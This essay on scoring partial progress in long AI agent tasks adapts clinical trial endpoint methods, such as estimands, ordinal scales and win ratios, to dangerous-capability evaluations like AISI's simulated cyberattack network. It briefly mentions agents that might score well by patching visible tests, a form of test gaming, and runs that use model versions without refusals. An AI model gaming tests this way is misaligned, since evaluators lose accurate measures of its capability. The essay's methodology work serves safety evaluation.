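# Scoring partial success on long agent tasks with clinical trial endpoint methods

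## Partial success, capability thresholds and clinical endpoints

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task by itself over many steps. Developers and governments test agents partly to find out whether they could do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. These tests increasingly use long tasks, which agents often complete only in part, so evaluators have to decide how much credit to give for partial progress. Medical statisticians face a similar problem because patients in a trial can end up in states between full recovery and death. Some of their methods compare these outcomes without assigning points to each state.

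If breaking into a simulated company network takes 32 steps, pass/fail scoring gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first step and to one that completes 31 and fails at the last.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a network of this kind, and its early results were similar. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, GPT-4o, a model from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same allowance. The best single attempt in the study completed 22 steps. No attempt completed the whole network, so pass/fail scoring would have shown no progress over those eighteen months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records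 that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Pass/fail scoring could distinguish between models again at that point, but that was rather late for a warning.

### Runs, milestones and budgets

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, under a fixed *budget* of time, tokens or steps. A *milestone* is an intermediate state of the task that an evaluator can check. *Completion* means reaching the task's final goal.

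Milestones are *nested* if an agent can reach each one only after the one before. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gives an example from capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises on deliberately vulnerable machines. Each challenge has a single solution path, and its checkpoints follow that path: identify a service, recover credentials, get a first foothold on the machine, gain higher privileges. Many tasks have no such order. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long office and professional tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes an expense claim in which the agent must find the right account codes and attach the right receipts, in either order.

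Much of the partial progress on long tasks can be explained by multiplying the success rates of the stages. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each with probability 0.8. If the repairs are independent, it completes all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For *n* stages with a constant success rate *p* and no recovery from a failed stage, the probability of finishing is *p*ⁿ. With 32 nested stages and a 95% success rate at each, about 19% of runs reach the end, 5% fail at the first stage, and the remaining 76% stop in between. The paper offers *p*ⁿ only as a null model to compare real runs against, since real agents sometimes recover from mistakes and sometimes carry them forward.

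On real benchmarks, agents often make substantial progress on tasks they don't complete. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,145 runs by 15 models with a three-hour limit, and 16.8% passed. On 30 of the tasks, which require the agent to reproduce the behavior of a scientific or engineering program from examples of its output, the average score was 0.221 under pass/fail and 0.653 with credit for progress. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the best agent completed 20.6% of tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. No model in the comparison completed any of the longest tasks, which would take a person more than 163 minutes.

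Giving partial credit can change which model ranks first, though. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but a clearly lower completion rate (13.0% against 18.2%). An evaluator who publishes only one of these measures therefore determines which model appears better.

The budget matters about as much. AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the token budget from 10 to 100 million, and performance had not levelled off. In Li and colleagues' three-hour runs, 42% of the successes came after the first hour, and a one-hour limit would have ranked Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth. More time can also lower the score. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) below the agent's score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles where later moves ruined earlier work. An evaluator therefore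 has to decide whether a milestone counts once the agent reaches it or only if it still holds at the end of the run.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

These choices matter because some of the scores inform decisions about a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's or government's rules call for further safeguards or review. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers' policies and lists such thresholds among their common components. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the logic as "if-then": if a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, its developer must determine whether safeguards make further training or deployment acceptable.

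Capability thresholds differ from risk thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example of a risk threshold: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. Agent tests give direct evidence of capability, but estimating risk from them requires further assumptions about who would use the agent, and against what.

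Evaluators can read a capability threshold as an absolute question or as a relative one:

- **Absolute:** can this agent do the harmful task often enough to matter?
- **Relative:** is this agent materially beyond a reference, such as an earlier model or people with internet access only?

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the same distinction for risk. Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is the difference from a baseline. Marginal risk is generally easier to measure.

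How much an agent improves on its predecessor doesn't determine whether it crosses a capability threshold. An agent that completes a harmful task in 2% of runs, compared with 0.5% for its predecessor, succeeds four times as often but still fails 49 times out of 50. An agent that succeeds in 60% of runs, compared with 58% for its predecessor, adds very little, yet both may be well above the threshold.

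What counts as "often enough" also depends on whether the attacker can retry. If an agent completes an attack in 3 runs out of 10 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A 30% success rate may therefore be enough for an attacker whose failures go unnoticed, but an attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders needs a much higher rate.

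A relative threshold is unclear unless it specifies the baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concerns models that significantly enable non-experts to create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources", a phrase that doesn't specify the resources. Some developers use the resources of a fixed year, such as what was online in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum considers this useful because, if the baseline improves every year, each new model can look like a small addition to what everyone already has. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds also mention human performance without specifying whether the humans already have AI help. That paper covers trials that randomize people to work with or without AI. Most agent evaluations have no human participants, but they can use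 the same statistical tools.

### The vocabulary of trials

In a standard drug trial, half the participants receive the treatment and half a placebo, and investigators compare the two groups' results, as the statistician John Lawrence explains in the *Guidance Recap Podcast* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each group is an *arm* of the trial. The outcome investigators use to judge the trial is its *endpoint*, which for a flu drug might be a reduction in fever.

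Heart disease can kill patients or put them in hospital, so a heart trial may need a *composite endpoint*, which combines several outcomes into one. Investigators can measure the time until a patient is hospitalized or dies, whichever comes first, or they can count all the hospital stays and deaths. Both methods count a hospital stay the same as a death, although patients don't see them as equal. Lawrence says that a good result on a composite may also leave it unclear whether the drug affected all of the outcomes or only one.

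An *ordinal scale* avoids that by ranking outcomes without stating the distance between them. Stroke trials often grade patients on seven levels from no symptoms to death, and investigators can agree on the order without agreeing on how much disability equals a death. Agent milestones also suit an ordinal scale. The best early run on AISI's network completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), which AISI equates to about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need (43%). The run clearly got further than one that stopped at step 10, but how much further depends on whether progress is measured in steps or expert hours.

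The last term is *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate. Investigators should define it before they design the trial, according to FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an international guideline that the agency adopted. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists its five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure, and a way of handling "intercurrent events". These are events after the start of treatment, such as a patient taking an additional medicine or dying, that change what a measurement means or whether it exists.

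Agent runs can also have intercurrent events, such as a model refusing to continue halfway through a simulated attack. The evaluator can count the refusal as part of the outcome, so that the run fails at the milestone it had reached. In the FDA guideline, this is a composite variable strategy. Or the evaluator can estimate how far the agent would have got if it had not refused, which is a hypothetical strategy. This is the more natural choice if the worry is that somebody will remove the safeguards, but it probably requires extra runs with a version of the model that does not refuse.

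How to score a run that exhausts its budget also depends on the endpoint. If the endpoint is "furthest milestone within 10 million tokens", a run that stops at the limit has a complete result. If the question is whether the agent could ever reach a later milestone, the same run's result is missing data. Scores also depend on where the agent starts. Peng and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which agents score about 80% or more when each milestone starts from a clean, correct copy of the code, but the best score is 38% when agents must continue from their own earlier work. Both scores can be correct because they estimate different things.

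With these terms the translation from trial to evaluation is fairly direct:

| In a clinical trial | In an agent evaluation | On AISI's simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Run | One attempt at the network |
| Treatment | Agent (the model with its tools and instructions) | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Control | Reference agent, or people with internet access only | GPT-5.5 |
| Follow-up time | Budget | 10 or 100 million tokens |
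| Trial centre or stratum | Task | The 32-step network |
| Endpoint | Completion, or furthest milestone | All 32 steps, or the number completed |

A stratum is a subgroup within which investigators compare treatments, such as the patients at one hospital. A task corresponds to a stratum because runs on the same task share its difficulty, much as patients at one hospital share its doctors.

Trials often report a comparison between arms as an odds ratio. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Claude Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 runs, so its odds were 6 to 4, or 1.5. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, so its odds were 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The *odds ratio* is 1.5 divided by 0.43, or 3.5, although Mythos Preview succeeded only twice as often (60% against 30%). The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates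 when success is rare (2% against 1% gives an odds ratio of 2.02), but the two differ more as success becomes common. With only ten runs per agent, the estimate is also very uncertain. The usual approximate 95% interval around 3.5 extends from about 0.5 to 22, so we cannot tell from these twenty runs alone which agent is better.

### Where the analogy is weak

More runs would narrow that interval for this one network but reveal almost nothing about the completion rate on another. Evaluators choose their tasks rather than sampling them from a population. About 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* came from the team's own brainstorming and annotation, and *OSWorld 2.0* acknowledges that overall scores may depend on the task mix. At the upper end, AISI's estimates of how long a cyber task models can handle rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Trial patients are seldom a random sample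 either, but investigators can at least compare them with the population of people who have the disease. Evaluators cannot make the same comparison because nobody has a list of all the harmful tasks an agent might attempt.

Evaluators can repeat runs, an advantage that medical researchers lack. *Model Medicine* (2026) points out that an AI "patient" can be copied, so a researcher can treat one copy and leave an identical one alone. Cost limits the number of runs (GPT-6-astra cost an estimated $397 per task in the tests of Li and colleagues), but well-funded evaluators can still collect enough to make a trivial difference between two agents statistically significant. Statistical significance therefore can't define "materially" in the relative question, and somebody has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts.

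The most serious weakness is that an agent's milestone matters only for what it shows about risk. An agent that steals a password inside a simulated network has hurt nobody, whereas a patient who leaves hospital able to walk has gained something, whatever happens next. Agent milestones can also show less about risk than they seem to. AISI's networks are small and undefended, its agents start with access, and the institute says its evidence does not show how these capabilities would translate to defended, real-world systems. In biology, according to the Frontier Model Forum, help from a model may not be enough to get someone past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory or acquiring dangerous materials.

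The closest equivalent to a milestone in medicine is the surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for the strokes and deaths people care about. Investigators can rely on blood pressure only if they have evidence that a treatment that lowers it also prevents strokes. An evaluator who relies on milestones needs a similar argument that an agent that reaches step 22 is closer to doing harm than one that stops at step 10.

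## How long agent tasks are scored now, and where weights enter

Benchmark designers give each milestone some credit, add it up and report an average. They mostly don't try to show how much closer each milestone brings an agent to the goal. The choice of credit, even equal credit for every milestone, can change which agent scores higher.

### Adding up subtasks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, use the usual formula. Their 46 tasks, which later became the core of version 2.0, each have several subtasks. When a run ends, a grader gives subtask *k* a score rₖ between 0 and 1, and the score of the run is

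R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

The weights wₖ are equal by default, and the designers put more weight on the final goal "when needed".

Some subtasks are yes/no checks, such as whether all the unit tests pass. Others earn partial credit. A reproduced measurement scores 1 if it is close enough to the original, and its score falls linearly to 0 as the error grows. In games, the score can be the share of levels won. All these scores use the same scale, so a measurement whose error is halfway between the full-credit and zero-credit limits earns half as much as a passing test suite. The designers give most of the weight to hidden, harder tests and little to the ones the agent can see, so that an agent can't score well by patching the visible examples. That seems sensible for preventing cheating, but these weights don't reflect how close the agent is to finishing.

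The benchmark counts a task as solved if R is at least 0.95. Of 782 runs by 17 models, 50 passed, 241 scored below 0.05, and 491 were in between. Near misses (0.75 up to 0.95) were almost twice as common as passes. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks but had five near misses.

The weights also affect the pass rate when the cut-off is 0.95. A run that misses one of ten equally weighted subtasks scores 0.90 and fails, but if the missed subtask has 4% of the weight, the run scores 0.96 and passes. Only a pass rate that requires a perfect score stays the same under all positive weights. Grok 4.5, the best model in the study, solved 13 tasks at the 0.95 cut-off and 9 with a perfect score.

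In version 2.0, Li and colleagues fixed faulty tasks and graders, added 31 tasks, doubled the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours and graded the work every 30 minutes. They kept the 0-to-1 scale, but for the new tasks in which the agent reproduces a program's behavior, they replaced a pass/fail result with six ordered stages. Each stage needs a value, and these values are also weights. The large gap between pass/fail and partial scores on these tasks therefore depends partly on the values given to the lower stages.

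*OSWorld 2.0* averages 27.25 checkpoints per task. The grader compares the final state of the computer with all of them, in no fixed order, because there may be several valid ways to do the work. An agent that reaches a checkpoint and later undoes it gets no credit for it. The checkpoints are weighted, and human reviewers check that the weights are "balanced". About 11.5% of the total score comes from a language model's judgment of things like whether an email is appropriate.

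On all three benchmarks, the agent with the highest partial score leaves most tasks unfinished:

| Benchmark | Agent with the highest partial score | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | Grok 4.5 | 51% | 19.6% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-6-astra | 69% | 42.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, leaderboard of December 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | 77.7% | 44.3% |

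Using more tokens per run widens or narrows these gaps depending on the model. In the original *OSWorld 2.0* tests, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was only about five points higher, but it completed about 1.6 times as many tasks. The extra tokens mostly helped it finish the last part of the work, which adds little to the partial score when a task has 27 checkpoints.

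The two measures also rank models differently on other benchmarks. Across the 17 models in the first terminal benchmark, the rank correlation between pass rate and mean score was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, each model made 200 attempts across 25 tasks. Gemini had a higher mean score than Claude Opus (0.513 against 0.438), but Opus completed the task in more attempts (84 against 77). The 95% intervals for the mean scores overlap heavily (0.363 to 0.662 for Gemini and 0.282 to 0.596 for Opus), so a different set of banking tasks might well remove the disagreement.

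The current *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard has a similar reversal within a single model. Claude Opus 5 completes 36.9% of tasks at its "high" reasoning setting and 33.3% at the next setting up, while its partial score rises from 68.9% to 73.1%. Differences of about four points may not mean much, though, because two entries for Opus 5 at maximum reasoning differ by 13 points in completion.

 

*Bank-World* also makes some requirements mandatory. An agent that fails any of them scores zero for the attempt, whatever else it got right. Other designers ask the evaluator to set weights directly. The "graceful degradation score" in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) multiplies each completed subtask by a "criticality weight" and adds up the results. Somebody has to choose these weights for each task.

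*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents that do AI research, weights three stages of a run equally, which gives the checkpoints within them unequal weights. It takes the agent's best score so far at each of 20 checkpoints and averages these scores within an early stage (checkpoints 1 to 5), a middle stage (6 to 10) and a late stage (11 to 20). Because the late stage has twice as many checkpoints as each of the others, each late checkpoint counts half as much as an earlier one. An agent that scores zero through checkpoint 10 and is perfect from then on gets 0.33, but it would get 0.50 if all 20 checkpoints counted equally.

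### Equal weights are weights

Suppose a task has four nested milestones, and the fourth is completion. Agent A stops at milestone 2 in every run. Agent B completes the task in half of its runs and reaches no milestones in the rest.

| Weights of milestones 1 to 4 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (pass/fail) | 0.00 | 0.50 |

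B scores 0.50 under any weighting because each of its runs earns either full credit or none. A's score is the share of the total weight on the first two milestones, so A scores higher than B whenever that share is more than half.

An evaluator could defend any of these rows. If an attack does no harm until it is complete, the weight belongs on completion. If the second milestone is a working foothold that a human attacker could take over, the early milestones should get more weight. Using equal weights is also a judgment that getting from nothing to milestone 1 is worth exactly as much as getting from milestone 3 to completion, though it looks neutral because nobody had to argue for it.

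With nested milestones, this problem doesn't arise for single runs. A run that stops at milestone *k* has earned the first *k* weights, and that sum grows with *k* as long as every weight is positive. Any positive weights therefore put two runs in the same order. The trouble starts with the average. If the weights add up to 1, an agent's mean score is

mean score = Σ wₖSₖ

where Sₖ is the share of its runs that reach at least milestone *k*. For A, these shares are 1, 1, 0 and 0. For B, they are 0.5 at every milestone. A is ahead at the first two milestones and B at the last two, and the weights determine how much of one makes up for the other. If B had matched or beaten A at every milestone, no choice of positive weights could have put it behind.

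When milestones are not nested, weights matter even when comparing two single runs. In the expense claim from *OSWorld 2.0*, one run might get the account codes right and the receipts wrong, and another the reverse. Neither run got further than the other, so their scores differ only if account codes and receipts have different weights.

Evaluators can also change how much each part of a task counts by changing the list of milestones. Suppose an evaluator splits A's first milestone into finding the machine, listing its services, and identifying the vulnerable one. The task now has six milestones and A passes four of them, so its score under equal weights rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If the evaluator splits the last milestone into three instead, A's score falls to 0.33. B still scores 0.50 in both cases, and neither agent has done anything differently. Peng and colleagues note that the number of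 stages in a task depends on how somebody chose to divide it, and is not an intrinsic property of the task.

AISI's average number of completed steps is the same formula with 32 equal weights, without the final division by 32. When AISI converts steps into expert hours, it weights the steps unequally.

### Weights from difficulty

Basing the weights on how hard each step is can make them less arbitrary. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes a scale that could supply such ratings. The scale rates the difficulty of an attack scenario before any agent attempts it, so it gives no partial score that could differ from an agent's completion rate.

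The authors of a scenario split it into steps and rate each step from 0 to 10 on five capabilities, such as reconnaissance, exploit development and avoiding detection. The ratings refer to how hard the step would be for a human. With *n* ratings cᵢ, the score of a step is

step score = ln(Σ exp(cᵢ) − (n − 1))

The hardest capability largely determines a step's score. Ratings of 3.0 and 1.9 combine to 3.2, and two ratings of 3.0 combine to 3.7. The same formula then combines the steps into a scenario score, and Irregular adds one-fifth of a separate rating for the planning needed to coordinate the operation. In its worked example, a ten-step imitation of the Russian espionage group APT29, the hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole scenario scores 5.4, in the medium band.

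The formula implicitly weights a step with score *s* by exp(*s*) − 1, its contribution inside the logarithm. The hardest APT29 step, moving to a second computer with stolen credentials, has a weight of about 29. A later step that scores 0.8 has a weight of about 1.2, so the hard step counts roughly 24 times as much. Using the scores themselves as weights would count it about four times as much, and counting steps would weight the two equally.

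The logarithmic formula improves on counting because a step with zero difficulty adds nothing, so nobody can inflate the score by adding trivial steps. It still relies heavily on judgment, since Irregular uses predefined weighted averages within each capability and calls the division by five its "current best estimate". A step's difficulty for humans may also be a poor predictor of its difficulty for agents. Irregular recommends reporting each step's score alongside the total, because very different scenarios can have the same total.

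### Multiplying milestones instead of adding them

For many threshold decisions, the evaluator wants to measure the completion rate rather than give credit for progress, but that rate may be too low to observe. If an agent completes a task once in 1,000 runs, the evaluator needs 1,000 runs on average to see one success, and each run may take hours.

Phuong and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method estimates the probability of completion as a product:

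P(completion) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability that the agent reaches a milestone given that it has reached the previous one. To estimate it, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already done the earlier work. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution for that earlier work.

Testing each milestone separately can make the estimated completion rate much more precise. Suppose a task has four milestones, and the agent has a 0.2 probability of reaching each one from the one before. The completion rate is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. In 100 full runs, the chance of seeing no successes is 85%, and the standard error of the estimate is about 2.5 times the rate itself. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the standard error is only about 0.4 times the rate. The amount of work is similar, since each of the 400 attempts covers about a quarter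 of the task.

The product has no weights, and splitting a milestone doesn't change it as long as every successful run still passes through the new pieces. That condition is demanding, because the method assumes that a run can complete the task only by passing every milestone in the given order.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks easy enough to check it against real completion rates. The tasks had between two and eight milestones and involved programming, logic and arithmetic. GPT-4o attempted six, and the older GPT-3.5 attempted the other four. Each model made 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone, with attempts at later milestones starting from the model's own successful runs.

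Højmark and colleagues graded the full runs in two ways. When a run had to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order, the method worked well, and only one task's actual success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval around the estimate. When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and seven of the ten actual rates fell outside the interval. The estimate was 39% for a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, where the actual rate was 79%, and 56% for a task about quantities of freon, where the actual rate was 91%.

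Two of the seven misses are small enough to be chance (an actual rate of 76% against an upper limit of 75.3%, and 25% against 23.2%), because the actual rate is also an estimate, based on 100 runs. The other five are too large for that. They occur because agents often reach the right answer by skipping a milestone or completing them in a different order, and the product leaves those runs out. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favored the method, so the bias is probably worse on open-ended ones. This bias is dangerous in a safety evaluation because it makes the agent look less capable than it is.

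When an agent was stuck at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had the model propose several next actions. A human expert went through them from most to least probable and picked the first that made progress. Picking the *i*-th proposal multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so the estimate halves even when the first proposal is fine. On a trivial task where the model repeatedly doubles a number over eight submissions, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is about what eight halvings produce. Højmark and colleagues found almost no relation between these estimates and actual success rates.

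### Starting from declared checkpoints

Peng and colleagues propose testing the same product as a prediction. The evaluator divides the task into stages beforehand, measures the agent's success rate at each one from a declared checkpoint, multiplies the rates, and compares the result with the completion rate on full runs. The "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the predicted completion rate divided by the observed one. In their example of four repairs, the predicted rate is 41%. If the agent completes only 10% of full runs, the residual is about 1.41, and something about the long run is making the work harder than it was in the separate stages. For the scavenger hunt above, the residual is about −0.7, because the agent did better than predicted.

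A positive residual is plausible for real software work. Peng and colleagues cite *ChainSWE*, a set of 100 chains of bugs in which each fix builds on the last. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

The milestone method can give an estimate that is too low because it leaves out alternative routes, or too high because it starts each stage from a clean state. On some tasks the two errors may cancel, which would make the method look better than it is. Full runs are the only real check, but they are uninformative when the completion rate is close to zero, which is when the method is most needed.

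An evaluator has to declare which files and access the agent starts with at a checkpoint, whether it sees a history of earlier work, how much budget it has, and whether it learns the goal of the stage, because small differences in these details change what the estimate means. For example, telling an agent "now use the password you found" reveals that the password is useful, which an agent in a full run would have to work out. Peng and colleagues make their case with other people's benchmarks and have not yet tried the full procedure on any benchmark.

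### Failures before the tested capability

A milestone count can also mislead readers about which ability an agent lacks. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built security tasks that mark the point where the agent can first use the ability under test. They call reaching this point "exposure". Their main task is meant to test whether agents can hold on to information. The agent has to find a generated value on a network, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value again. Exposure happens when the agent sees the value.

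Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs, but poor memory can explain at most one of its ten failures. The other nine came before it had seen the value it needed to remember. It completed 5 of the 6 runs in which it saw the value. *OSWorld 2.0* makes a similar distinction when it labels a difficulty as handled, blocked or untested in each run.

Shao and colleagues then used a design borrowed from clinical trials to test what was stopping the model. In matched runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash received either a hint about which services used which protocol or a placebo message of the same length with no useful content. Among 87 valid pairs, the model saw the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and completed the task in 94.3%, compared with 65.5% and 64.4% with the placebo. This kind of failure would be worrying for a dangerous capability, because a human attacker with modest knowledge could supply the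 same hint. The agent's 64% completion rate alone would understate what the two could do together.

The diagnosis did not hold for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on that model with the same messages and task instances, the hint had the opposite effect, and seeing the value no longer reliably predicted completion. Evaluators who want to know where an agent fails would have to repeat this work for each new model.

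## Setting the outcome levels and their order of priority

Heart trials have a version of the equal-weights problem because their composite endpoints usually count only a patient's first event. Redfors, Gregson and colleagues (2020), in *The win ratio approach for composite endpoints*, point out that a patient who needs a repeat artery procedure at three months therefore counts as worse off than one who dies at six months. If the first patient later dies, the analysis does not count that death.

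### Why the first event can mislead

CLEAR tested bempedoic acid, a cholesterol drug, in almost 14,000 patients. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, break its main result down by type of event:

| Event | Bempedoic acid (6,992 patients) | Placebo (6,998 patients) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death | 269 | 257 | +12 |
| Stroke | 135 | 158 | −23 |
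| Heart attack | 261 | 334 | −73 |
| Revascularization (a procedure to restore blood flow) | 435 | 529 | −94 |
| At least one of the four | 819 | 927 | −108 |

About 11.7% of patients on the drug had at least one of these events, compared with 13.2% on placebo. Most of the improvement came from fewer revascularizations and heart attacks, which Pocock and colleagues consider the two least important of the four events, while slightly more patients died on the drug. Twelve extra deaths among more than 500 could easily be chance, so this isn't evidence that the drug is dangerous. But someone who saw only the last row might well think the drug saved lives.

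EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of empagliflozin for heart failure, lost information in another way. Its main analysis counted only each patient's first event, either cardiovascular death or a hospital stay for heart failure. It left out 148 of the 463 cardiovascular deaths because those patients had already been in hospital for heart failure. The trial's counts imply that 85 of the omitted deaths were in the placebo group and 63 in the drug group, a difference of 22. The drug group had 25 fewer cardiovascular deaths overall, so the main analysis missed 22 of those 25.

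This problem doesn't always change the conclusion. *Use of the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ferreira, Jhund and colleagues, 2020) re-analyzed 16 trials with death ranked above other events, and most results were close to the originals. The two analyses differ when a treatment affects one component and not another. Digoxin kept heart failure patients out of hospital but didn't reduce deaths, so ranking deaths first weakened the evidence for it (the z-score, which measures how far a result is from no effect, fell from 4.5 to 3.1). Agents can also differ unevenly across outcomes. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 earned more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

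If an evaluator scored agents by their first event, a run would count as a success as soon as it reached any milestone. When milestones are nested, the first one reached is always milestone 1, so the score would depend only on what is usually the easiest part of the task.

Investigators could instead give each event its own weight. According to Pocock and colleagues, difficulty in agreeing on the weights has limited this method's use, and trials have increasingly used rankings.

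### A single scale or a ranked list

One way to rank outcomes is to put every patient on a single ordinal scale. Many stroke trials use the modified Rankin scale:

- 0: no symptoms
- 1: symptoms but no significant disability
- 2: slight disability
- 3: moderate disability, but able to walk alone
- 4: unable to walk without help
- 5: bedridden and in need of constant care
- 6: dead

A scale can also combine benefits and harms. Evans and colleagues proposed the *desirability of outcome ranking* (DOOR) in 2015 for antibiotic trials. Investigators define a few overall outcomes, from clinical benefit without side effects down to death, and assign each patient to one. If two patients have the same outcome, the one who took antibiotics for fewer days can rank higher.

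The other way is a *prioritized composite endpoint*, which keeps the outcomes separate and compares two patients on one *tier* at a time, moving to the next tier only if they are tied. In a heart valve replacement trial listed by Redfors and colleagues, the tiers are death, disabling stroke, hospital stays and a questionnaire about the patient's health, in that order.

Investigators also have to choose how to compare patients within a tier: by whether an event happened, how soon, how often or how severely. Redfors and colleagues discourage comparing only whether it happened, because that discards information. They suggest comparing strokes by severity and heart failure by the number of hospital stays. But for completion of an agent task, comparing only whether it happened is probably right, because differences in speed can go in a lower tier.

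### Both rankings for one task

Suppose a task has four nested milestones, the last of which is completion. The agent has a fixed budget and may ask a human for help. An evaluator could define this ordinal scale:

| Level | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 7 | Completes the task without help |
| 6 | Completes the task with help |
| 5 | Stops at milestone 3, without help |
| 4 | Stops at milestone 3, with help |
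| 3 | Stops at milestone 2, with or without help |
| 2 | Stops at milestone 1, with or without help |
| 1 | Reaches no milestone |

A prioritized list for the same task could be completion, then furthest milestone, then less human help, then lower cost. The two methods rank these five runs in almost the same order:

| Run | Result | Help | Cost | Level on the scale | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
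| P | Completed | None | $140 | 7 | 1 |
| Q | Completed | 3 answers | $90 | 6 | 2 |
| R | Milestone 3 | None | $60 | 5 | 3 |
| S | Milestone 3 | None | $200 | 5 | 4 |
| T | Milestone 2 | None | $20 | 3 | 5 |

R and S tie on the scale, but the list puts R ahead because it was cheaper.

The scale is more flexible than the list. An evaluator concerned mainly with agents that act entirely alone might want to rank R (milestone 3 without help) above Q (completion with help), and can do this on the scale by swapping levels 5 and 6. The list can rank R above Q only if help moves above both completion and milestones, but then an unaided run that achieves nothing also ranks above Q.

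With nested milestones, a tier for completion doesn't change the order of the runs, because a completed run has also reached the furthest milestone. The tier is still useful for reporting because it shows how many comparisons depended on completion and how many on earlier progress.

Help is hard to use as an outcome because a hint can easily move a run up a level, as the placebo experiment by Shao and colleagues showed. Help counts as an outcome only if the agent decides when to ask for it. If the evaluator decides which runs get a hint, the hint is part of the treatment, and both agents should get hints equally often.

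Cost is the most doubtful tier. It matters to an attacker with little money, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent can do the task. Two runs almost never cost exactly the same, so cost would break nearly every remaining tie and could dominate the result. An evaluator interested only in capability could leave it out.

### Alternative routes and milestones without an order

Højmark and colleagues found that agents often reach the right answer without passing the expected milestones. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by defining levels as states ("has control of the target machine") rather than actions ("has used the stolen password"). A completed run should also count as having reached every milestone. Otherwise, when two completed runs tie on completion, one that took a shortcut can lose on the next tier because it skipped milestones.

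Unfinished runs that take different routes are harder to compare. The evaluator could ask experts how much work remained when each run stopped, then use their estimates to place both routes on one scale. These estimates would function much like weights, but they would at least describe something specific. If the experts can't agree, calling the two runs tied seems better than inventing an order.

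The same applies to milestones that an agent can reach in any order, such as the account codes and receipts in the expense claim from *OSWorld 2.0*. The evaluator can use three levels (both right, one right, neither right) without deciding whether codes matter more than receipts. This assumes that getting only the codes right is as good as getting only the receipts right.

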